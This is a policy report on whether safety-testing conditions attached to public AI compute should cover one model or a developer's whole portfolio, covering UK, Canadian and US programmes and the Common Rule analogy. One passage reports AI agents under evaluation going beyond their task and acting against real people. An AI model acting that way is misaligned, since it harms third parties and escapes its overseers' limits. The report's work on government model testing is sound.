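# Safety testing as a condition of public compute: one model or the whole developer

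## Public compute, testing conditions and the ways to draw their scope

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that a government owns, pays for, subsidises or hosts on its land. Universities, start-ups and some larger companies use it to train and run AI models. A government that supplies it can set terms of access, such as a testing condition. This requires the recipient (the company, university or other body that gets the computing power) to let a government body, or someone that body approves, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

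Whoever drafts a safety-testing condition has to decide which models it covers. Model-level scope covers only models that the recipient trained, wholly or partly, on the public compute. Developer-level scope covers all of the recipient's models, including those it trained on computers it paid for itself. For a university group with a single project, the two scopes cover nearly the same models. If a company trains one small model on a state supercomputer and its largest models elsewhere, government testers have a right to see the largest ones only under developer-level scope.

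### What governments supply and what they ask in return

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) sorts public compute into four families. Davies and Vipra wrote the study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for AI and data policy, and drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US.

- General direct provision: the state builds large supercomputers for many kinds of science, AI among them. The US Department of Energy's machines are an example, as are those of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme.
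- AI-focused direct provision: the state supplies systems built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Examples are the UK's AI Research Resource and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).
- Decentralised provision: public money supports a network of smaller data centres, which may be public or private. China's cities own such centres, and India's Open Cloud Compute gives access to small private ones.
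- Market-based provision: the state hands out vouchers or subsidies, and users buy time from commercial suppliers. The IndiaAI mission works this way.

The type of public compute programme affects how a condition can be enforced. An agency that runs its own supercomputer can see who used it and for how long. Under a voucher scheme, the work happens in a commercial data centre, and Davies and Vipra note that public institutions then have less control over both the infrastructure and what users make with it. Other programmes supply mainly land and power. A US executive order of January 2025, for example, offered federal sites to companies that would build AI data centres at their own expense.

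Governments fund public compute chiefly because chips are expensive. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) point out that universities cannot buy chips on the scale that companies do, because the knowledge they produce is free for anyone to use and earns them little. Public programmes are still small compared with industry. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the NAIRR pilot offers about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is probably too little to meet the US research community's needs for one year. A programme of that size mostly supports models well behind the strongest commercial ones, so a testing condition limited to models trained on it would mostly lead to tests of those weaker models.

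The reason to ask companies for something in return for public compute is the risk that the public pays and private interests collect most of the benefit, which Davies and Vipra call value capture. They see this risk most clearly in AI-focused facilities, where large technology companies may train models on public systems and keep all of the resulting value. Governments have already begun to set conditions. According to Nagar and Eaves, EuroHPC gives companies free access if they commit to publishing their results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) lists "development practices and safety requirements" among the common conditions of access, although requirements for open publication and particular licences were the most common. Terms giving the state a share of profits or equity were rare.

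In February 2025 Davies and Vipra went further in their third recommendation, which is that governments explore conditions on users' access. They write that requirements for responsible AI practice and safety testing "could also be incorporated", with advice from regulators and standards bodies. They do not say which models a user would have to submit. Their neighbouring examples, publishing research findings and sharing trained models, concern work done on the public machines, which suggests that testing would cover only the models developed there. But the recommendation does not rule out a wider duty. The same passage also warns against terms so restrictive that they deter valuable research.

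### How developers build models and how governments test them

A model may be trained only partly on public compute, because developers build models in stages that need not happen in one place. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from a huge body of general data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behavior, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining generally needs large amounts of computing power, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Post-training has also grown, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the rise of "reasoning" models to large-scale post-training on top of a pretrained model. A developer could therefore pretrain a model privately and give it its most worrying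 skills on a public machine, or do the reverse.

Training is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws and proposals use this number to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the standard threshold. There is less agreement about which operations to count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) contrasts counting pretraining alone with counting all the computing used to develop and deploy a model, and warns that the fuller count is more intrusive because someone must find out what the computers were used for.

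Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, makes the count of training operations even less informative. The second model can pick up much of the first one's skill with far fewer operations than the first one needed. To know where the skill came from, a tester has to look at the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or outputs went into it.

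Two government bodies do much of the testing. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other, in the US, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which it signed its current agreements with developers. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

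*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gives an idea of what a recipient would be agreeing to. CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can find capabilities the safeguards might hide. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

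One kind of test has a model try to break into a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Another kind measures uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. In November, the US agency NIST published draft guidance on uplift tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

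Access for these tests depends mainly on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned 17 days later. The US arrangements are also voluntary. The government finalised a testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A testing condition would make access a contractual duty, at least for the models within its scope.

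### Six possible scopes

The table lists the scopes roughly from narrowest to broadest. The first two are model-level and the last two are developer-level.

| Scope | Models the recipient must submit | An example of what it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of training | Those with more than half of their training operations on public compute | A model built mostly on the state's machines |
| Any training | Those with any training operations on public compute | A privately pretrained model brought in for a short post-training run |
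| Lineage | Those above, and later models built from their weights or outputs | A successor distilled on the recipient's own computers |
| Site | Every model developed, changed, run or stored at the supported facility | A privately trained model that the recipient only runs there |
| Developer | All of the recipient's models, wherever trained | The recipient's strongest private model |
| Developer with affiliates | All of the recipient's models and those of its affiliates | A model trained by the recipient's parent company |

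The first two scopes depend on *P*, the number of training operations a model received on public compute, and *Q*, the number it received elsewhere. The majority scope applies when *P* is greater than *Q*, and the any-training scope applies when *P* is greater than zero. The majority scope therefore needs a reliable figure for *Q*, which only the recipient has. It also needs a rule on whether *Q* includes the operations used to train an earlier model on which the new one builds. If it does, a company can retrain a large private model at length on the public machines and still keep the public share of training below half.

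Lineage scope closes only part of that gap, because it covers the descendants of a publicly trained model but not a private model that never used the public machines or anything made on them. It also becomes unenforceable once the weights leave the recipient's control, since a stranger who downloads and alters the model has not signed the agreement. The government would need a licence that binds anyone who later obtains the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a related point about regulation, which is that lawmakers may want different obligations for the original developer and for someone who later modifies the model.

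Unlike lineage-based scope, site-level scope covers unrelated models run at the facility but not descendants trained elsewhere. It suits programmes in which the government contributes a building or land, because nobody has to trace what each chip was used for. It makes little sense for a voucher that a user can spend with several cloud companies.

Affiliates are companies that control the recipient, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. If a developer-level duty does not cover affiliates, a group can easily narrow it by having a small subsidiary apply for the public compute while the parent keeps the important models. Treating the two companies as one requires an aggregation rule, which counts separate companies or pieces of work as one when deciding whether a condition applies. Narrower scopes also need aggregation rules, for example to decide whether two training runs three months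 apart, on slightly different data, produced one model or two.

### The case for each side

Supporters of model-level scope argue that because the public paid for part of one model, it should get a say over that model only. For example, a hospital group that trained a scan-reading system on a national supercomputer has received nothing towards its other software. Requiring the group to submit all of its software for testing would look more like regulation than a condition of access.

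A narrow duty is also easy to administer. Under direct provision, the operator's own records show which jobs ran on its machines, so an official can list the covered models without inspecting the recipient's records. Testers are also scarce. ABC News puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls. Testing long lists of low-risk models from every recipient would take up time that testers need for other work.

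A condition that covers the whole developer may also deter applicants. A company that must hand over unguarded versions of everything it makes will weigh that against the value of the grant, and may well turn down a modest allocation of chip time. Davies and Vipra's warning about overly restrictive terms applies most strongly here, since many start-ups and researchers want only a small cluster of GPUs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. That condition would also apply to the whole company, but it would be much harder to refuse, because a frontier developer needs the chips and can do without a public grant.

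The first argument for covering the whole developer is that its most capable model may be one it trained entirely on its own computers. Under model-level scope, the government could test a minor model thoroughly but have no right to test the one that worries it. Part of the risk also lies outside any single model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, whereas outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Some writers on regulation have concluded that rules should attach to companies rather than models. For a testing condition, the evidence supports the slightly weaker conclusion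 that testing only publicly trained models can miss the source of a risk.

The second argument is that computing power is interchangeable. If a company moves its translation model onto a public cluster, it frees its own chips to train a coding agent. The public has then in effect helped to pay for the agent, although the public facility has no record of it. This depends on what the recipient would have done without the help, and it holds if the company would have trained the translation model anyway. The argument fails for a university department that could not otherwise have trained anything, because the help frees no chips. Davies and Vipra found that academic researchers remain the main users of many public systems, so the argument applies to only some of today's recipients. It is strongest for companies with large computing resources of their own.

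The third argument is that any rule based on where training happened gives the recipient a reason to arrange its training to evade the rule, by splitting stages between machines or distilling a public model into a private one. Lineage and aggregation rules can block particular routes, but they require more record-keeping and lead to more disputes over what counts as the same model. A developer-level duty avoids most of those questions, though it still requires deciding who the developer is.

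A broad duty also need not mean testing every model. The recipient could give an assurance, a written promise to follow a set of rules across the whole institution, filed once rather than for each project. US institutions that experiment on human subjects already work this way, and an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve such research, then examines the individual studies. An AI developer might similarly promise to report all its models and submit only the most capable for testing. That would answer much of the complaint about cost, but not the objection that the public paid for one model and is asking about the rest.

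## Conditions in public compute programmes so far

The UK and Canada both attach written conditions to the computing power they give AI developers. The published terms cover lawful use, eligible spending, security and reporting, but neither country's terms require recipients to submit their models for safety testing. A US executive order of January 2025 did call for a testing condition, which would have applied site by site. Companies that owned or ran large data centres on federal land would have had to help the government evaluate the models at those sites.

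### The UK's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives academics, public researchers and smaller companies time on supercomputers at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. Bristol's machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), and is the country's most powerful public system.

In April 2026 a parliamentary question asked what binding terms, monitoring and audits stopped people from using AIRR to train models that infringe copyright. Baroness Lloyd (2026) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that all users must enter formal access agreements with the host universities and the funders. If there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach, the host can investigate, suspend or end the user's access, and withdraw their allocation of computing time. Contractual remedies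 may follow. She described no routine monitoring or audits. The remedies apply to any breach of the conditions of use, so they would also apply to a breach of a testing condition if AIRR had one.

Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, the person who clicks to accept makes a contract with the university on behalf of their employer, so the contract binds the organisation as well as the individual. But the organisation's promises cover only its use of the machine. It may use Isambard-AI solely for the research project it described beforehand, it is responsible for everyone working under its accounts, and it must share useful results with the public. A company that signs promises nothing about models it trains elsewhere. A developer-level condition would therefore need wording that covers the company's other work.

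A few of Bristol's clauses come close to requiring tests. The terms define a user's "Material" as the software and data it brings to the machine and the results it derives there, which would include a trained model's weights. The university can ask for information about this material to check compliance, and can share details with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, but information about a model is much less useful to a tester than a working copy with its safeguards removed. Another clause requires users to run AI in line with government guidance as well as the law. If the government published guidance recommending tests before release, this clause might make them a contractual duty, though its wording is general enough that a user could reasonably dispute that.

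Bristol could add a testing clause without renegotiating each agreement. It may change the terms in good faith, for instance to keep up with new technology or regulation, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the machine. But a user that had finished training could avoid them by no longer using it. Similarly, the remedies Lloyd listed, suspension and lost computing time, affect only recipients that still need the machine. Many safety tests make most sense on a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the recipient may need little more computing time. A testing condition would need a remedy that still applies after the project ends, such as repayment of the value of the computing time or a bar on future awards.

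UKRI's own conditions do not cover the models that users train. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces part of the grant agreement under which UKRI paid for Isambard-AI. It defines the funded project as buying, installing and running the machine and managing access to it, and expressly excludes users' research. The grant's rules on ethics approval and misconduct therefore apply to how Bristol runs the machine, not to a model that a visiting team trains there. Some duties do pass to users, who must publish their results, must not do the research for private gain and must not put the university in breach of its grant.

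The same grant also sets broader conditions on the university as an organisation, alongside those on the project. The university must have clear policies on harassment and whistleblowing, and it must tell UKRI about upheld harassment allegations against people directly involved in UKRI-funded work. UKRI also periodically reviews how research organisations manage their grants. These organisation-level conditions are easy to meet because they require policies, reports and records.

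These documents treat AI safety mainly as a subject of research. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* says one purpose of the grant is to support "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The intended users include the government's Frontier Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. The government thus planned for its own testers to work on Isambard-AI, but did not require the machine's other users to send them models.

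AIRR awards time project by project. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) to use over 6 or 12 months. An organisation could submit any number of applications. Reviewers considered how applicants would handle ethical and responsible research, and each winner receives an offer letter with the terms of the award. These terms could include a duty to test, but the call doesn't mention one.

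The call also limited the share of a company's project costs that public computing time could cover. The limit was 70% for a small firm doing industrial research and 35% for a medium-sized firm doing experimental development, and the company funded the rest. Because project costs can include staff and software, the limit does not apply to the public share of training operations. A company could pay for its engineers and do all of the training on Isambard-AI.

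The largest of these awards could supply about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for training a model, a fiftieth of the common 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for extra scrutiny. This rough estimate assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about two-fifths of its rated peak, so one GPU hour supplies 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Even if one team had all 5,448 chips for a whole year, it would reach only about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A testing condition that used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and counted only operations on Isambard-AI would therefore cover no model trained there within a year.

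A team that starts from the weights of a strong open model can change the model's behaviour with a small part of an award. To cover the modified model, a condition would have to count the operations used to train the original, or apply however short the run on public compute was.

Start-ups can also get AIRR time through Sovereign AI, a government scheme that invests in British AI companies. The scheme offers each selected start-up up to 1 million GPU hours, according to its *Procurement* page. The companies undergo due diligence, and the scheme expects them to comply with all applicable laws. Lloyd's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) gave Parliament a similar account of the checks on companies that receive investment. These checks cover the company as well as its project, but the company would have to obey the law anyway.

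A UK government press release announcing AIRR access for six start-ups said that Sovereign AI would get a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. The right applies to the company, whatever computers it uses later. The UK has therefore already obtained a company-level term from some recipients of public compute, which weakens the claim that a compute award can justify only terms about work on the public machine. However, a right to invest is much easier for a start-up to accept than a duty to hand over all its models, and many would welcome the money.

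AIRR has also tried commercial suppliers. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in cloud computing. Every user must follow the system's operating procedures and can face criminal liability for a breach. Applicants should also take part in an evaluation of how well the programme works, through surveys and interviews, but they can withdraw from it.

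### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

Canada's AI compute fund subsidises what smaller companies pay cloud suppliers. In November 2026 the government added C$700 million, bringing the fund to C$1 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*. By then the fund had committed more than C$118 million to 89 firms, an average of about C$1.3 million each. The new phase pays a larger share of the bill when a company uses computing owned and run in Canada.

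ISED, the federal department that runs the fund, sets out the terms of the first phase in its *Program Guide* (2025). Recipients are companies with fewer than 500 employees and a project that needs between C$100,000 and C$5 million of computing. Each company signs a contribution agreement and reports every year on its spending and technical progress. It alone is responsible for meeting the agreement's objectives, even if it works with partners. As in the UK, the company's duties relate to the funded project.

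The closest thing to a safety condition is in the application. ISED's *Application Guide* asks companies to assess their project's risks and explain how they will reduce them, including through any human review that catches the model's mistakes. Officials can use the answers to choose between applicants. Neither guide gives the government or an outside body a right to test the model. This written assessment falls far short of the tests that CAISI and AISI run.

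A rule based on training can miss models that the public helps to pay for. The fund subsidises inference (running a finished model to serve customers) as well as training, so a company could train a model entirely on its own computers and claim the subsidy only for running it. Even the any-training scope would not cover that model. A condition for this kind of programme would have to cover models that the company runs with the subsidy as well as those it trains with it.

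Some of the Canadian terms already extend beyond the funded work. Applicants must have a strategy for protecting intellectual property that results "directly or indirectly" from that work. A testing condition with the same wording would resemble lineage scope, since a later model distilled from a funded one results indirectly from the funded work. The drafters would still have to decide how many generations of models to include.

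The guide's rules differ in how they treat corporate groups. It allows one application per business number, which does not obviously stop two companies with the same owner from each applying. But a company cannot claim for its own computing if it or one of its subsidiaries is a compute supplier. ISED looked beyond the individual company where it saw a risk of firms paying themselves with public money.

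Canada's programme has more leverage than one that can only cut off access to a machine. A company pays its supplier first and claims the money back, up to four times a year, and ISED can refuse funding if reports are missing. Some contributions are also repayable. ISED could hold back the last payment until testers had seen the model. Under the current rules, however, the subsidy covers only payments to compute suppliers, so the company would have to pay for staff time spent on testing.

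### Executive Order 14141

On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Departments of Defense and Energy each to identify, if possible, at least three federal sites to lease for "frontier AI data centers" (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, less than a month after the deadline for the two departments to develop their leasing frameworks.

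Under the order, a facility counted as a frontier AI data centre if a company could use it, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, either in performance or in the computing used to develop it. The definition set no fixed number of training operations, so the standard would have risen as models improved. Because the definition covered the facility and not any particular model, the conditions would have applied even if the company trained only small models there.

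In return for meeting the conditions, companies would have received land and faster permits, but no subsidy. Section 4(h)(iii) made them responsible for all costs, including a fair market price for using the land. The argument for model-level scope, that the public should have a say only over the model it paid for, has little force here because the public would not have paid for any model.

Three of the lease terms in section 4(h) dealt directly with models. Each department had to require them as far as its legal authority and the national interest allowed.

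Section 4(h)(iv) required adherence to security standards for equipment, data and model weights that anyone "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored" at the site. This would have helped to prevent theft, but it did not require testing of what a model could do.

Section 4(h)(v) was the testing condition. Private parties that owned or operated a frontier data centre on a federal site had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed CAISI later that year. The two sides would work together on research and evaluations to assess national-security and other significant risks. The duty applied to any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", and also to models that people handled as part of their work there. Each of the five verbs brings in different models:

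- "Developed" covers a model that a company trains at the site.
- "Acquired" covers a model that a company buys, licenses or downloads in the course of its work there.
- "Modified" covers a model that arrives already trained and goes through post-training at the site.
- "Run" covers a model that only serves customers from the site, wherever the developer trained it.
- "Stored" covers a copy of the weights that nobody is using.

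The phrase about work performed on the site is slightly broader. If engineers there modified a model held in another data centre, the government could have argued that the clause covered that model too, even though its weights never reached federal land. The order did not explain how closely a model had to be connected to work on the site.

The clause specified little about the tests. It set no pass mark or deadline for testing, did not require a company to hold back a model that performed badly, and did not mention versions with safeguards removed. A memorandum of understanding often records intentions more than enforceable duties, so a lease could have obliged a company to sign one that promised very little. Much would have depended on the memorandum's terms, as with CAISI's later voluntary agreements.

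Section 4(h)(vii) was narrower. It required owners and operators to help the government use AI for national security, including through "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models "developed on Federal sites". They also had to offer the government access to those models, and to "critical resources derivative of such models", on terms no worse than market rates. The order gave no reason for the difference in scope, but the two clauses had different purposes. A dangerous model is a concern at a site even if it was trained elsewhere, so the broad wording suits a clause about risk. A right to use what companies make on federal land fits more naturally with models they develop there.

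The table applies the testing clause and the assessment clause to six models.

| Model | Testing under 4(h)(v) | Assessment under 4(h)(vii) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from start to finish at the site | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained elsewhere, then post-trained at the site | Yes, as "modified" | Open to dispute |
| Trained privately and only run at the site | Yes | No |
| Downloaded from another developer and stored at the site | Yes | No |
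| Distilled elsewhere from a model trained at the site | No | Probably not |
| The same developer's strongest model, trained and kept elsewhere | No | No |

The second row is open to dispute because the order left unclear whether post-training counts as developing a model. Section 4(h)(v) lists "modified" separately from "developed", so a company could argue that 4(h)(vii), which uses only "developed", does not cover modified models. The government could reply that post-training now supplies so much of a model's skill that it is plainly part of development. For the distilled model, the words "derivative of such models" might have given the government a right to buy access, but they did not extend the recurring assessments to it.

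The third and sixth rows show how site-level scope works. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant and a much stronger research model in its own data centre in another state. It then moves the coding assistant to the federal site to serve customers and leaves the research model where it is. The testing clause covers the assistant, although the site contributed nothing to its training. The clause does not cover the research model, even if that is the model the government is worried about. If an engineer later saves a backup of the research model at the federal site, the clause covers that model too, because it is now "stored" there.

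So a developer could control which models the government saw by deciding where to keep them. How much that would matter depends on the site. A company that had paid to build one of the largest data centres in the country would probably want to run its best models there, because keeping them away would waste much of the investment. A condition covering only the models at that site would therefore come fairly close to covering the whole developer. But a company with a few thousand GPU hours on a university machine gives up almost nothing by keeping its best model elsewhere.

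The clause could also have covered far too many models, because it set no minimum size or ability and engineers download and store many small or outdated models. The institute could have justified ignoring most of them, since the stated purpose was to assess significant risks. But the institute would first have needed a list of the models on the site, and 4(h)(v) did not require anyone to keep one.

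### When the data centre's owner is not the developer

The testing clause bound the owner or operator of the data centre, who did not have to be the company that makes the models. Section 4(h) of the order said that the leasing frameworks should not require the owner of the infrastructure to be the same party as its operator or those who work at the site. When choosing between bids, the departments were to consider plans for training by the applicant "or third-party partners".

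One company might therefore own the building, a second run the computers and a third rent them to train its models. The first two would sign memoranda with the institute. The third would have no duty under 4(h)(v), because the order bound only private parties that had a contract with one of the two departments. The operator might hold the developer's weights only in encrypted form, or under a contract that forbids sharing them. It could then pass on the institute's request and offer computers for the tests, but not hand over the model.

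Another lease term, in section 4(h)(viii), would have made this more common by requiring owners and operators to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms. Each of these customers could bring models covered by the words "run, or stored at the site" without having an agreement with the government. If a developer owned and operated its own data centre, as section 4(h)(x) envisaged, the problem would arise only for its customers' models.

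The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which obliges the first party to impose the same duty on everyone it deals with. A lease could have let the operator rent computers only to customers who agreed to testing. Section 4(h) did not prevent the departments from adding such a term, but 4(h)(v) did not require one. Isambard-AI already has a suitable chain of contracts, since the University of Bristol makes an agreement with each user's organisation and holds that organisation responsible for the accounts it creates. A programme still at the planning stage, such as California's public cluster CalCompute, could include a testing duty in similar contracts from the start. The contracts would then bind the developer, but only for its models at the facility.

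## Human-subjects research: how a funding condition spread across institutions

The Common Rule is a set of US federal regulations that protects people who take part in studies that a federal agency conducts or supports, so it works much like a funding condition attached to a single project. For many years, most US research institutions also applied it to studies that no federal agency had paid for. The Common Rule did not require this, and many institutions later stopped.

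Under the Common Rule, an IRB must normally approve a study before it begins, and researchers must usually get participants' informed consent. Some low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys, is exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the rule for research that HHS conducts or supports.

### One assurance per institution, one review per study

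Under the Public Health Service Act, anyone who applies for HHS money for human-subjects research must assure the department that they have an IRB to review it. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, which the office wrote in 2025 to justify a shorter form, describes most of the process:

1. An official who can legally bind the institution signs a Federalwide Assurance (FWA) and files it with OHRP. This is a promise to follow the Common Rule whenever the institution takes part in research that the rule covers.
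2. Before the institution can spend an HHS award on such research, the funding agency confirms that it has an active FWA. Other federal agencies accept the same document.
3. An IRB reviews each covered study. The IRB can belong to the institution or to an outside organisation that has a written agreement with it.
4. The institution tells OHRP about unexpected risks to participants, serious or continuing breaches of the rule, and any study whose approval the IRB has suspended.
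5. The institution renews the FWA every five years.

An institution files a single Federalwide Assurance (FWA), but the Common Rule applies study by study. Suppose a university has two studies under way, a vaccine trial with a federal grant and a sociologist's unfunded interviews. Its FWA lists neither study. The Common Rule covers the vaccine trial because of the grant, but it does not cover the interviews unless something else makes it apply to them.

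Small institutions once had to file a separate document, the Single Project Assurance, for most HHS awards that involved human subjects. The Federalwide Assurance replaced these documents with a single form, which reduced paperwork without bringing more studies under the rule. Similarly, a developer could sign one testing agreement covering all its future awards of public compute and submit only the models it trained with that compute.

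The Office for Human Research Protections counted 12,533 active Federalwide Assurances on 27 February 2025, including some from institutions outside the US. It estimated that an application on the shorter form would take 20 minutes, down from 30.

The rule is mandatory only for federally supported studies, which are often a minority of an institution's research. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) is a private body that accredits institutions' systems for protecting participants. At accredited academic organisations in 2021, the median share of research with government sponsorship was 18%, and the median share that was unfunded or internally funded was 58% (AAHRPP, 2022).

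Federal support can take forms other than money. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, the terms that institutions accepted from 2017, defined it as "any funding or other support" from the US government. OHRP's 2025 draft of new terms refers to "funding or other material support". Free time on a government supercomputer would probably count under either wording, so public compute alone could bring a human-subjects study under the Common Rule.

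An institution also cannot avoid the duty by passing the work to someone else. Under HHS guidance, an institution that receives a direct HHS award for human-subjects research generally counts as taking part in it, even if another institution's staff do all the work with participants. By contrast, the testing clause in Executive Order 14141 had a weakness, since it bound the owner or operator of a data centre but not a customer who trained models there.

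### Four routes to research that the government did not fund

The most direct route was a box on the FWA form. By checking it, a US institution promised to apply the Common Rule to all its nonexempt human-subjects research, whoever funded it. An earlier OHRP statement describes two versions of this promise on the 2014 form. The institution could promise to apply only the Common Rule, which is subpart A of the HHS regulations, or also the subparts with further protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children.

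Checking the box also gave OHRP authority over the additional studies. *Surprise! “Checking the Box” Is Still an Option on the Federalwide Assurance* (Hartsmith, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that tests, without federal money, whether a new checklist improves its preparation for surgery. If the hospital has checked the box, it must still determine whether the project is nonexempt research, and if so it must follow the Common Rule. Hartsmith, who worked for a company that runs IRBs commercially, also pointed out that some provisions of the revised rule were unclear for such studies. One was the requirement to post consent forms for clinical trials online, which seemed to apply only to trials with federal support.

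A university can also use internal policy to require its researchers to follow the Common Rule in every study, without promising the government anything. Running one review system is simpler than running two, because staff do not have to sort studies by funder or move a study between systems when its funding changes. Pascoe's 2014 blog post for an association of research-ethics professionals, *To Check or Not to Check (the Box)…That is the Question*, lists continuity and stability as the advantages of keeping the box checked. An internal policy has the same advantages.

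Accreditation encourages such policies. AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* requires an organisation to apply its protection programme to all research, regardless of who funds it, though procedures can differ between studies. About half of accredited organisations had unchecked the box by 2013.

Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone doing research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal regulations, whether or not the federal government supports the work. Virginia has its own rules for human research but exempts studies that are already subject to federal ones. A Virginia university that checked the box could therefore move its studies without federal funding from state rules to federal rules, and unchecking it could reverse the change. State law may help explain why a particular institution followed the Common Rule in all its studies.

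The last route did come from the Common Rule. Before its 2018 revision, the rule required each assurance to include a statement of ethical principles for all of the institution's human-subjects research, regardless of funding. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) described this as a duty to give assurance that the institution would protect participants in all its research. In practice the duty was light, because an institution could write its own statement or adopt an existing one, such as the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics. The statement did not require an IRB to review unfunded studies under the Common Rule's procedures or put those studies under OHRP's oversight.

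The federal rule required institutions to state principles for all their research but let them decide whether to follow its detailed procedures in studies without federal support. OHRP says that the Common Rule did not require the box. The procedures came to apply widely because of institutions' own choices and state law.

### How many institutions checked the box

The available counts show that fewer institutions checked the box over time. According to IRB Advisor's *Experts* (2013), a trade-press report, more than three-quarters of institutions checked it in the 1990s. A study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that 162 colleges and universities unchecked it between 2006 and 2010. IRB Advisor also gives figures from OHRP and AAHRPP for roughly 2012. In the table, the shares that made the full promise are the remainders after subtracting the other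 two groups.

| Choice on the form, about 2012 | All research organisations (OHRP data) | AAHRPP-accredited organisations |
|---|---|---|
| No extension to other research | 37% | 51% |
| Common Rule only | 32% | 22% |
| Common Rule and the additional subparts | 31% | 27% |

On these figures, 63% of research organisations still applied the Common Rule to all their nonexempt research, although about half of those (32% of the total) had dropped the additional subparts. People sometimes count this 32% with the 37% that unchecked the box, which overstates the retreat.

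The comparison with the 1990s is rough because the FWA dates only from December 2000, so the older figure must refer to similar promises in earlier kinds of assurance. The difference between the two columns is more striking. Accredited organisations, which had paid for an outside check on how they protect participants, were more likely than others to limit their federal promise. This makes it hard to read an unchecked box as indifference to participants. These organisations may simply have had enough staff to design their own procedures.

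### What institutions did after unchecking it

The evidence on what happened to studies without federal funding comes mainly from the people who managed the change. The University of Southern California (USC) unchecked the box in about 2006. Susan Rose, who ran its office for protecting research participants, told IRB Advisor that the university still required equivalent protection in these studies. USC allowed simpler procedures for those that posed little risk. It exempted some under new categories it had created and approved others for two years instead of one.

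As an example of the paperwork this avoided, Rose said researchers previously had to report it if someone got dry eyes from the screen while filling in an electronic questionnaire.

Stanford University stopped requiring annual reviews for about 1,000 active nonmedical studies. Researchers whose studies and funding had not changed could continue for three years without filing anything. The university checked some of them at random by asking for their latest signed consent forms. It also cut its application form for studies of existing medical records from 22 pages to six. Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Milwaukee, introduced a faster review for similar studies by its trainee doctors. Studies that met its criteria no longer needed participants' consent.

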